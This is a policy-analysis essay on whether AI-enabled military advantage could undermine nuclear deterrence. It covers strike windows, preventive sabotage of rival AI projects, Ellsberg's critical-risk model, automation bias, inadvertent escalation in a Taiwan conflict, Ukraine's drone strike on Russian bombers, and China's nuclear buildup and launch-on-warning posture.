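Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt. Suppose the leading state takes B years to build a system that threatens its rival's weapons, while the rival takes N years to notice and another C years to field a countermeasure that works. The leader then has a window of

N + C − B

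years in which to use its advantage. If the result is zero or less, there is no window.

Suppose a radar constellation takes four years to build. If the rival notices after one year and needs two more to build tunnels and decoys, its defenses will be ready a year before the constellation is. Suppose instead that the new system is software that is better at finding submarines in sonar data the leader already collects. If the software takes six months to install, the rival suspects nothing for two years, and a response takes another year, the leader has a window of two and a half years.

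Winter-Levy thinks hidden software advances are more likely than new hardware to create such a window, because other states can see satellites and missile defences being built. But software is limited by what existing sensors pick up. The improvements that could overcome this limit, such as millions of new sensors in the sea, are the slowest to install and the hardest to conceal.

The present lead looks short by this measure. In 2026 pimpale estimated that the United States led China in AI by about seven months, and that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to become capable of a disarming strike. If China reached the same level of AI seven months after the United States, it would have 17 to 53 months to work on countermeasures with equally good AI before the United States was ready. pimpale replies that the lead could grow, because better AI helps build better AI,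 and that the leader could answer each countermeasure faster than the other side could invent the next.

A short lead also matters more if research is moving faster. At ten times the normal speed, seven months of research would equal almost six years at the normal speed. A lead of 20 to 30 years, like the coalition's over Iraq, would then take two to three calendar years to build, which fits Aschenbrenner's main estimate. Building that lead in six months would require research to run 40 to 60 times faster than normal. Even then, the leader would have only those six months to turn its designs into working equipment.

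The AI lead needed to undermine a nuclear deterrent would depend on the rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not undermine China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Its assessment of Russia is more pessimistic, because Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI despite its huge arsenal. But it mainly predicts that Russia would decline economically and collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did, which is not evidence that anyone could find Russia's missiles. The paper predicts that small nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm.

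A country that leads in AI might also work around a rival's deterrent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests making a long series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war, and Goldstein and Salib expect an AGI superpower to win proxy wars more easily. These approaches could work to some extent, because nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are very high. But such pressure has limits. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have an economic advantage of about a thousand to one over North Korea, yet still can't make it give up things it cares enough about.

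Finally, the leader would have to choose between surprise and intimidation. If it built its strike forces openly, pimpale argues, the rival might give in without a war, but would also have time to prepare. If it built them in secret, perhaps by disguising nuclear weapons in orbit as a space data centre, it would keep the rival from responding but could not use the forces as a threat. The secret plan would also fail if a single spy exposed it in time.

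### What faster thinking can shorten

Suppose an undersea surveillance network would normally take ten years, half of it for design and analysis and half for manufacturing, installation and sea trials. If AI did the first half a hundred times faster, the project would still take a little over five years. pimpale cites the general rule behind this, Amdahl's law, and expects military research to become limited by how fast people can run experiments.

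| Task | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| New sonar | Theory, design, simulation | Building prototypes and testing them at sea |
| Radar satellites | Design, paperwork, image analysis | Making and launching hundreds of them |
| Underwater drones | Navigation software, battery design | Manufacturing, travel to patrol areas, repairs |
| Plan for a first strike | Choosing targets, timing, wargames | Training crews and persuading the leader |

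Sonar conditions change with the seasons, so a trial that covers both winter and summer takes about half a year however fast the AI can think. Simulations could replace some trials, but engineers would need measurements from the sea to check them. Factories are easier to speed up if robots can build and run them, as in Aschenbrenner's scenario. Pimpale's forecast of lower costs doesn't depend on such robots, which makes it more cautious but leaves more of the physical work at its present speed.

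AI is already speeding up some of the work done on computers. By 2026, according to pimpale, leading models had begun making new discoveries in mathematics and physics. pimpale rated them poor at reasoning about physical objects, which matters for designing hardware, but blamed a lack of training data and expected rapid progress once AI companies paid to collect it.

In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues wrote that the case for AI substantially advancing science was getting stronger, but that very few measurements of its effect existed. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, the same tenfold speed-up as in their thought experiment. They also quote the researchers Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI might slow science down if good predictions from flawed theories keep people using those theories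 for longer.

One of their examples, the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, bears directly on submarines. AI had shown promise in this search, though nobody had confirmed a breakthrough. Such materials could make very sensitive magnetic sensors easier to use at sea, but they would not remove the background noise that limits the sensors' range.

The discoveries in mathematics and physics make very fast design and analysis more plausible than when Aschenbrenner wrote. But they provide little evidence about the rest of the work, which includes building sensors and testing them at sea.

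### Why a lagging state might act first

A state that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to interfere before that happens. It might sabotage the leading state's AI training runs, corrupt its data, disrupt its chip supply or attack its data centres. Pimpale thinks interference would work only if it came early, because once the lead is large enough, the leading state will already have trained the AI it needs.

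Pruet and colleagues compare two cases. If AI improves gradually as states spend more on it, a lagging state can usually afford to wait. If it improves abruptly, waiting may cost more than attacking. Let p be the chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage if left alone, q the chance that sabotage would prevent this, L the loss to the lagging state if it happens, and C the cost of sabotage, including any war that follows. Sabotage then looks worthwhile if

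p × q × L > C

Suppose L is 100, C is 20 and sabotage has an even chance of working. The lagging state gains by acting if it thinks p, the chance of a decisive advantage, is above 40 per cent. If AI progress is gradual and L is only 30, sabotage isn't worthwhile even when p is 100 per cent.

All of these numbers are beliefs, and they could easily be wrong. After the first Soviet nuclear test, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, but the Modern War Institute doubts that anything similar will reveal a rival's first superintelligence. Horowitz adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people tend to overestimate a new technology early on, so a state might take great risks to stop a threat that didn't exist. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think preventive war is especially plausible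 if rivals can't credibly promise not to exploit an advantage.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought the first state to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive American response. Governments do not yet seem to be acting on the fear of a rival gaining such an advantage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr reports that American officials expect to stay ahead, and that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which no moment of defeat is approaching.

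Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If any state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disable the project, using anything from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's country without nuclear weapons, and that there is no clear threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence first might also block the attack. These objections are serious for large-scale physical attacks but weaker for small-scale sabotage, which is more practical but may only delay a well-protected project. Mazarr also points out that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, which was stable because neither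 side could gain by striking first.

David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND propose making such attacks less useful. Their paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy doesn't depend on winning the race to AGI or slowing it down. Mazarr favours a similar approach, which includes dispersing and hardening AI facilities, and adds mutual promises not to attack them. Resilience would reduce q in the formula above, and with it the temptation to attack. But it would also take away the lagging state's last means of stopping a rival that really was about to disarm it. That state would have good reason to accept that loss only if it still trusted its own submarines and missiles to survive.

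## How could vulnerable nuclear forces turn a crisis or a conventional war nuclear?

A state that expects to lose its deterrent over several years has time to dig tunnels, build decoys or sabotage its rival's AI, but in a crisis it may have only hours. Strategists call a crisis stable if neither side would gain by striking first. Vulnerable weapons make a crisis less stable because they give both sides a reason to hurry. The state that owns them might lose them by waiting, and its rival might destroy them by striking now.

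### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling first analysed this problem for RAND in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958).

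Daniel Ellsberg, then also at RAND, worked out when such a fear would justify a nuclear attack. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he defined a state's "critical risk" as the chance of an enemy attack above which the state does better by striking first. Written in terms of costs, it is

critical risk = (F − N) / (S − N)

- N is the cost of the situation if nobody starts a nuclear war.
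- F is the cost of striking first.
- S is the cost of being struck first.

A state that waits will suffer a loss of S if the enemy attacks and N if it doesn't. The formula gives the chance of attack at which the average loss from waiting equals F. The losses in the table are invented.

| Situation | N | F | S | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| The state gets better at counterforce | 0 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
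| The enemy gets better at counterforce | 0 | 40 | 160 | 25% |
| The enemy moves its weapons to submarines nobody can find | 0 | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| The state is losing a conventional war | 30 | 40 | 100 | 14% |
| It is losing and is also better at counterforce | 30 | 10 | 100 | Striking pays at any risk |

Better counterforce lowers the critical risk, the probability of enemy attack above which a state would rather strike first than wait. It does so on both sides, because it makes striking first less damaging for the state that has it and waiting more dangerous for its enemy. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. They would have added to an American first strike but done little to deter a Soviet surprise attack, which could easily have destroyed them. A conventional war also lowers the critical risk a great deal, because a state that is already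 suffering has less to lose.

Schelling found that fear between two calculating opponents can jump suddenly, though he had expected it to build up gradually as each side worried about the other's worries. Suppose each side knows there is a 15 per cent chance that the other will attack by mistake or out of madness. Both will wait if their critical risk, the chance of being attacked above which a side should strike first, is 40 per cent. If new sensors cut one side's critical risk to 10 per cent, that side should attack. Its opponent can work this out, so it is now almost certain of an attack and should try to strike first. The risk of war has risen from the original chance of a mistake to almost 100 per cent, and the new sensors have left the side that has them worse off.

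Fear can build gradually if people act on nerves instead of calculation. Suppose each side starts with a 5 per cent chance of firing and adds half of the chance it perceives that the other will fire. Each side's chance then settles at 10 per cent. If each side adds nine-tenths instead, it settles at 50 per cent.

### Would any leader take the gamble?

Ellsberg thought his framework was at most "a machine for asking useful questions". It allows only two choices, striking or waiting, although a government could also disperse its launchers or telephone the other side. It doesn't include time, so it can't represent the value of waiting an hour for better information. Its estimates of how bad each outcome would be are guesses about a kind of war that nobody has fought.

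A single figure for the expected loss from striking first also hides the odds of catastrophe. An expected loss of 10 might represent a 90 per cent chance of escaping retaliation and a 10 per cent chance of losing 100. Many people doubt that any leader would accept that risk. Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that so much could go wrong in a strike on mobile launchers that an attacker would probably hesitate.

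Ellsberg's costs are supposed to include a leader's dislike of risk, so this objection amounts to saying that F is always well above 10. That is convincing in peacetime, when a leader can do nothing. It is less convincing if the leader is losing a war or believes the enemy is about to launch its missiles, because waiting is then risky too. The objection applies only to a strike meant to disarm the enemy. A weaker state with no hope of destroying its enemy's arsenal might still fire one or two nuclear weapons to frighten the enemy into stopping.

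### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Leaders act on what they believe their sensors can do, and that belief may be wrong. Suppose an AI system reports that it has located every enemy launcher, and the president thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the enemy will attack. If an attack would mean a loss of 100, the expected loss from waiting is 20. If the president trusts the report and puts the expected loss from striking first at 10, striking looks better. But if the system has missed several launchers and the true figure is 40, the expected loss from striking first is twice that from waiting.

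Horowitz divides people's response to a new technology into three periods. In the first, they overrate it and are prone to automation bias, which means trusting a machine over their own judgement. The second is a "trust gap", in which the technology has improved but people underrate it, perhaps because of early accidents. In the third, which Horowitz calls calibration, people's beliefs about the technology come to match its performance as they gain experience with it.

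There is good evidence for automation bias. Horowitz describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable, but imperfect, automated aid. People with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft because of misplaced trust in the software that told friend from foe. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who know only a little about AI are especially prone to overconfidence, and many national leaders probably belong in that group.

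Horowitz's example of a trust gap is the Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred muzzle-loading rifles even after better ones had become reliable. Underrating a technology can be dangerous in early warning, where a good program might expose a false alarm. But an attacker that underrates its own ability to find launchers will hold back, which makes war less likely.

The risk also depends on what the defender believes about the attacker's AI. A defender that overrates it may disperse its forces in a panic or fire early to escape a threat that doesn't exist, while one that underrates it may stand firm in a crisis when it should back down. Horowitz and colleagues thought in 2019 that autonomous systems were more likely to be seen as improving counterforce than to improve it. If they were right, defenders could begin to fear this capability years before attackers have it.

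Leaders' confidence in a disarming strike may never become well calibrated, because calibration depends on experience and nobody can practise on a real enemy's arsenal. Conventional war is the nearest substitute. The 2026 campaign against Iran should make leaders more cautious, since most of Iran's launchers apparently survived, but a president who had heard only about the speed of the targeting might become less cautious.

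### How a conventional war reaches nuclear forces

A war can threaten nuclear forces even if nobody intends it to. Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, or of the systems that support them, so that an attack on one affects the other. It can cause inadvertent escalation, in which a state deliberately takes an action without realising that it crosses an enemy's red line.

In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), the political scientist Barry Posen warned that a major conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they never meant to make. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), he argued that ordinary fighting on land, at sea or in the air could create this pressure. One of his main concerns was the American plan to sink Soviet missile submarines early in a conventional war. NATO wanted to keep such a war conventional for as long as possible, but Posen thought this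 plan would turn it into the first phase of an attack on the Soviet nuclear force. Moscow might then use a nuclear weapon as a warning to back off.

In a later interview, *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, Posen said he had feared that the US Navy would press to send its attack submarines into the Barents Sea during a crisis, before any war had begun, because Soviet submarines were easiest to trail as they left port. He would have kept the American submarines behind the barriers further south, where they could still threaten the Soviet bastions. The Navy's mass sailings of the 1980s did not start a war, but they took place in peacetime, and Moscow might have reacted differently in a crisis.

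James Acton extended the argument to command and warning systems. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), he describes "incidental attacks", in which a state hits equipment to win a conventional war and in doing so damages its enemy's nuclear command. He thinks the risk is growing because conventional and cyber weapons can reach more of this equipment, and because the United States, and probably Russia and China, increasingly use the same systems for nuclear and conventional operations. The United States also cut back on spare systems after the Cold War. All three countries are developing plans to attack an enemy's command and communications in a conventional war.

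Early-warning satellites, for example, are probably the best existing means of detecting the launch of long-range gliding missiles. If the United States deployed conventional missiles of this kind, Russia would use its satellites to detect them, and American commanders would have a reason to destroy the satellites. Destroying them would also make Russia less able to detect a nuclear attack. If Russia relied on launching its missiles on warning, it might fear losing them unless it fired first.

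*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes two other ways such attacks could lead to nuclear war. In "misinterpreted warning", the victim wrongly concludes that a conventional attack on its warning or command systems is preparation for a nuclear one. The second involves the "damage-limitation window", the period in which a state believes it could still reduce the harm from a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons. If the state fears that attacks on its satellites and communications will soon remove that option, it may escalate before that happens.

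Acton later added a preface explaining that he did not think the United States could disarm Russia or China. He worried that leaders might not understand how badly an attempt would go. This strengthens the argument, because the pressure to act could exist even when both sides' deterrents are secure.

### Hunting attack submarines in a war over Taiwan

Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist who studies nuclear strategy, applied Posen's reasoning to China in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). Her 2021 testimony to a US congressional commission, *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship*, describes how the danger could develop at sea.

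Suppose China attacks Taiwan and the United States intervenes. Chinese attack submarines threaten American ships, so the US Navy tries to sink them. It also destroys the large, fixed and easily found radio transmitters on the Chinese coast that send the submarines their orders. Both are ordinary aims in a naval war.

But China's attack submarines also protect its missile submarines, which become much easier to hunt once their escorts are gone. The same transmitters carry orders to both kinds of submarine. Without them, Beijing could not order its missile submarines to fire, and Talmadge considers it very unlikely that it would already have given their commanders authority to launch. Beijing would also know little about how many of its submarines were still safe.

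The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) warns that if American forces hunted China's attack submarines, China could think they were hunting its missile submarines. If China sent more ships and aircraft to protect the missile submarines, these could clash with the American forces. Better sonar software and underwater drones would probably make the two hunts harder to tell apart, because a network that is good at finding one kind of submarine should also help to find the other.

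Bayes' rule shows how much Beijing's guess about American aims depends on whether it understands American war plans. Suppose Chinese leaders start with a 5 per cent suspicion that Washington means to disarm them, and then see the attacks on submarines and transmitters. If they think a disarming campaign would include such attacks 90 per cent of the time and an ordinary naval war 60 per cent of the time, their suspicion should rise only to about 7 per cent. If they think an ordinary war would include them just 10 per cent of the time, it should rise to about 32 per cent. With the invented values in the table, a 32 per cent suspicion would justify a first strike by a state losing a conventional war.

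Talmadge thinks China might destroy the American air bases that most threatened its arsenal, or explode a nuclear weapon at sea or over empty land as a signal. China would be extremely unlikely to try to disarm the United States. American attacks on missile launchers on land could add to the pressure. The DF-26 missile can reportedly switch quickly between conventional and nuclear warheads, so any attack on its launchers would also weaken China's nuclear force.

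China has badly misjudged a nuclear rival's intentions before. After Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards in March 1969, Moscow made veiled nuclear threats. Chinese leaders at first dismissed them, then became convinced on three occasions that an attack was imminent. They suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing was carrying nuclear weapons. They put their own nuclear force on alert and, according to Talmadge, appear to have considered using it. Archives later showed that the Soviet Union had never intended to attack. The episode is good evidence that leaders can greatly overestimate the risk of attack, though it also ended in negotiations.

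Others think Talmadge exaggerates the danger. Dennis Blair, a former commander of American forces in the Pacific, had put the odds of a nuclear exchange with China "somewhere between nil and zero". In a reply published by Arcanum (2018), he objected that Talmadge assumes an immediate, full-scale American assault on targets in mainland China and on Chinese attack submarines. *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, in *International Security*, examined pressure to use weapons before losing them, accidental or unauthorised launch, and attempts at damage limitation. It concluded that the risk of a conventional war escalating inadvertently was extremely low.

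Blair has a point about the mainland, since a president could choose a more limited campaign. The United States would find it harder to leave China's attack submarines alone while they were threatening American carriers. But Talmadge also calls the risk of Chinese nuclear use very low in absolute terms, and accepts that China might not be greatly alarmed by threats to a submarine force it already considers vulnerable. China also has many more land-based missiles than in 2021. Losses at sea alone would probably not lead China to use nuclear weapons. They would be more dangerous alongside attacks on missile bases, radars and command posts, because Beijing might then see a single campaign against its whole deterrent.

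### Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear force with conventional weapons. In Operation Spiderweb, which took 18 months to prepare, Ukraine's security service launched small drones from trucks inside Russia against four air bases. Some of the bombers there can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia also uses them to fire conventional cruise missiles.

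Estimates of the losses differ widely. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang 2025) drew on foreign officials and published image analysis. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* compared counts by several groups of analysts and added a count from satellite images.

| Estimate | Aircraft | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's security service | 41 | Damaged or destroyed |
| DeepState, from drone video | 25 | Attacked |
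| CyberBoroshno | 22–23 | Hit |
| The Insider, from satellite images | 15 | Destroyed |
| Liang | 12 | Destroyed, including one cargo plane |
| US officials | About 10 | Destroyed |

Liang's count of 12 aircraft includes seven Tu-95MS bombers, about 13 per cent of the 52 that Russia was thought to have, and four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers. CSIS quotes an estimate that the attack may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's working strategic bombers, but it also accepts a total of 40 aircraft, far more than the images confirm.

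Russia did not use nuclear weapons, but within days it launched a large conventional missile and drone attack on Ukraine. It called this retaliation, although it had been bombing Ukrainian cities throughout the war. Ukraine's strikes also forced Russia to relocate its bombers, according to *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run* by UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government. The attacks continued, and the Slovenian news report *Nov hud udarec za Rusijo* describes a second Tu-95 hit at the same airfield within six weeks. The bombers were still flying in November 2026, when the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported eleven in the air at once.

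The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that attacks like this in a local conventional war will not provoke a Russian nuclear response, because Russia's nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States. Russia's restraint is good evidence against the idea that any attack on a nuclear-capable weapon automatically leads to nuclear use, but it is weaker evidence about how likely nuclear use was. Even if the chance of a nuclear response had been 20 per cent, there would still have been an 80 per cent chance that Russia held back. The later strikes add some support, but they involve the same two countries in the same war.

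Russia also had unusually good reasons to stay calm. It still had its silos, mobile launchers and submarines, so losing some bombers barely affected its ability to retaliate. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not follow the raid with a disarming strike. Its motive was obvious, because the bombers had been attacking Ukrainian targets. None of this would be true of an American attack that sank Russian missile submarines during a war with NATO, so Russia's restraint in 2025 gives little reason to think it would tolerate one.

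## How have nuclear-armed states responded to the fear of counterforce?

Russia lost some bombers in 2025, but this did not put its deterrent in much danger because it still had silos, mobile launchers and submarines. A state with less confidence in its forces can build more weapons, hide them better or prepare to launch them sooner. China, whose arsenal is growing faster than any other, is doing all three. Russia and the United States started with far more weapons and have changed less.

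### China's buildup

In 2019 China had about 290 warheads, fewer than half of which could have hit the continental United States, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists have tracked the growth since then, partly from satellite images. They estimated about 500 warheads in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2024) and about 600 a year later in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The Pentagon makes its own estimates for Congress.

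| Date | Pentagon | Independent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Low 200s | About 290 |
| 2022 | More than 400 | – |
| 2023 to January 2024 | More than 500 | About 500 |
| 2024 to March 2025 | Low 600s | About 600 |
| July 2026 | – | About 620 |
| 2030 (forecast) | More than 1,000 | – |

China's warhead production slowed in 2024, according to the Pentagon's latest report, as summarised in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). Korda (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon has not repeated its 2022 forecast that China would have 1,500 warheads by 2035. Even 1,500 would be less than half the American stockpile of about 3,700.

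These forecasts have often been wrong. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon reported in 2020. That year the Pentagon underestimated future growth, expecting the stockpile to at least double within a decade. By the Pentagon's own count, it doubled in about two years. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, complains that the Pentagon's reports have a bad record on the growth of China's arsenal.

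Most of the growth is in land-based missiles. Since March 2020 China has been building 320 silos in three desert fields: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is also adding 30 silos for an older liquid-fuelled missile, the DF-5, which will bring the total for that missile to 48. The Pentagon thinks China has put missiles in more than 100 of the desert silos. Korda's team has not found enough evidence of this in commercial satellite images, but Korda says the Pentagon may be relying on spies or intercepted communications.

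China has also doubled the launchers in each brigade of the DF-31A, a mobile intercontinental missile, from six to twelve. The number of launchers for the DF-26, a mobile missile that can reach Guam, rose from 18 in 2018 to about 300, though perhaps only a third of them have a nuclear role. China has six missile submarines and is building more. Their new missile, the JL-3, has a range of roughly 10,000 kilometres, enough to hit the northwestern United States from the Bohai Sea, close to Beijing. The older JL-2 could not reach the continental United States from waters near China.

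Little of China's nuclear force could fire at short notice. Kristensen and colleagues' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* estimates that only about 34 warheads were on missiles in January 2026, with the rest in storage, but calls that figure very uncertain. American intelligence reported that some silo lids did not work properly. Xi Jinping has also removed several leaders of the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, in an anti-corruption campaign. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, these purges make him less likely to hand over warheads in peacetime.

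### What Chinese experts say they fear

Most Chinese authors do not think China needs as many weapons as the United States. According to CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), they argue that China is safe as long as both countries remain vulnerable to each other. But they think the weaker country has to improve its forces if the stronger one undermines its second strike.

*Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024) lists the American developments that worry Beijing. American nuclear weapons have become more accurate, and better satellites could make Chinese weapons easier to find. The United States has tested a ship-based interceptor against a target that imitated an intercontinental missile. In 2019 it left the treaty that had barred it from deploying medium-range missiles on land, so it could now put conventional ones near China.

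The location of the new silos suggests that China takes the threat of conventional attack seriously. The silos are deeper inland than nearly all its other bases for intercontinental missiles, and beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. They are also about 3 kilometres apart, too far for one warhead to destroy two.

*The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) uses Chinese-language sources to examine this mixture of nuclear and conventional fears. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. For example, American missiles meant for a conventional war over Taiwan might also threaten Chinese nuclear launchers, and China might build more launchers in response even if the United States had no plan to attack them.

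### Is survivability the main reason?

Zhang argues that China has always sized its arsenal against its main enemy. In the 1980s this was the Soviet Union, and once China could hit Soviet cities, it stopped building and making uranium and plutonium for warheads. That force could do little against the United States, which was then almost an ally. After 2011, Beijing came to consider the United States its main adversary. Zhang thinks that the military reforms of 2015–16 set the scale of the new force, and that the main concern was whether it could survive a US counterforce strike and get through US missile defences.

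Zhao agrees that these threats influenced Beijing but doubts that they are the main cause, for four reasons:

- American forces improved gradually, while China's buildup was sudden. China did not respond this way when Ronald Reagan announced a missile-defence programme in 1983 or when the United States left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002.
- Silos are an expensive answer to missile defence. China could have spent the money on decoys or on missiles that manoeuvre.
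- Senior Chinese experts were still calling the deterrent largely credible shortly before foreign researchers found the silos.
- Chinese state media dismissed the silos as windmills, although the government could have blamed American weapons for them.

Zhao's own explanation for the buildup is political. In 2016 Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's status as a great power, and Zhao thinks Xi expects a more impressive arsenal to persuade Washington to accept China's rise. Similarly, FAS's *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report* quotes the Pentagon's judgement that the buildup is almost certainly due to China's perception of growing strategic competition with the United States.

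Zhang's history can explain why China did so little in 1983 and 2002, since the United States was not yet its main adversary. But identifying the main adversary was itself a political judgement, so the two accounts are closer than they appear. The experts' surprise suggests that Xi decided without them, which could be true whatever his motive. Neither account easily explains the denials, because a government that wanted prestige would have a reason to show off its silos. Zhao says Beijing expected American satellites to find them anyway and denied them to gain time.

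China's choice of silos is the biggest problem for the survivability explanation. CSIS estimates that hardly any silo missiles would survive an American first strike unless China launched them early. The silos could still use up an attacker's warheads, because most will probably hold a missile with a single warhead and an attacker would probably aim two at each silo.

In *Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development*, Logan and Saunders (2023) compared six explanations for China's nuclear development with its forces and writings. They found strong evidence for three: a secure second strike, great-power status, and a "nuclear shield" that would deter the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan. They found weak support for bureaucratic bargaining, and the least support for battlefield use or a wish for nuclear superiority.

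The shield is a form of coercion, and some American analysts worry about it more than about the other motives. Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, points to Beijing's increasing belligerence and its refusal to rule out force against Taiwan. Analysts cannot easily distinguish this motive from survivability by counting weapons, because a missile that could survive an American strike would also make it riskier for the United States to defend Taiwan.

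Bureaucratic momentum may explain some details of China's buildup. Xi turned the missile force into a full military service in 2015 and lifted limits that earlier leaders had placed on its modernisation. Zhao says civilian experts lost influence, while the military gained more freedom to make its own operational decisions. This could have produced a less coherent force even if Xi ordered the buildup.

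The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China’s Nuclear Modernization Program* warns that the visible changes to China's nuclear forces do not clearly show what arsenal it wants or why. Future evidence could better distinguish between the possible explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Secure second strike | Growth slows once enough weapons could survive, or if the United States limits its missile defences |
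| Shield for a war over Taiwan | Growth follows preparations for an invasion, and China uses nuclear threats to keep others out |
| Status | Growth continues towards American and Russian numbers whatever the United States does |
| Bureaucratic momentum | The services acquire overlapping weapons, and changes of commander change what China builds |
| Battlefield use | China deploys low-yield warheads and trains to use them early in a war |
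| Superiority | China builds many more accurate warheads than it needs for retaliation, and ways to destroy American submarines |

The slower production in 2024 is slight evidence against the idea that China is rushing to match the United States, though factory problems could have caused it. The Pentagon now says that China is probably pursuing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons. Logan and Saunders wrote in 2023 that deploying such weapons would mark a significant change in Chinese thinking, so battlefield use is a more plausible motive now than it was then, although China may never deploy them.

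The most useful test would be whether China slowed its buildup if the United States limited its missile defences. Instead, the United States is planning a much larger defence called Golden Dome. If China continues its buildup, that will be consistent with nearly every explanation in the table.

Survivability is probably the most important motive for China's nuclear buildup. It explains the mobile launchers, longer-range submarine missiles, early-warning satellites and remote silos. It doesn't explain as well why China built so much so quickly, which may be partly due to Xi's concern with status.

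### Launching on warning

Silos would be much more useful to China if it could launch the missiles in them before an attack arrived. The Pentagon says China is building this ability, known as early warning counterstrike. It says Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, and that large radars can then confirm the warning.

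After the alert, Chinese leaders would have about 26 minutes before a missile from the United States arrived, assuming a 30-minute flight, and about 10 minutes before one from a submarine arrived, assuming a 14-minute flight. If they need at least 15 minutes to decide, as pimpale estimates, early launch might save China's silo missiles from American land-based missiles but not from a submarine attack.

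China has practised some of the steps. In a 2021 exercise, a commander who learned that an enemy missile would hit in five minutes launched on the spot instead of evacuating. The report of the exercise did not say whether the unit was nuclear. Erickson (2025) lists a December 2024 rapid-launch test among the main revelations in the Pentagon's latest report. Korda describes the test as several intercontinental missiles fired in quick succession from a training centre.

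The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cautions that none of this proves that China has adopted a launch-on-warning policy. China may only want to be able to disperse and fire quickly in a crisis. It could also launch on warning without breaking its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, if the warning was real.

The United States tries to guard against false warnings through "dual phenomenology", which requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that satellites and radars each produce one convincing false alarm a year, at random times. The chance that a radar false alarm follows a given satellite false alarm within ten minutes is about 1 in 50,000, so leaders who wait for both should face a false alarm from the pair only about once in 50,000 years. But if software merges the data into a single assessment, one fault in that software could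 cause a false alarm by itself.

In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) think China probably does not insist on two separate confirmations of an attack. Chinese military researchers want to merge data from many sensors, often using machine learning, to detect missiles faster and reduce false alarms. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found more concern about missing a real attack than about reporting a false one. More recently, an official at a Rocket Force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command.

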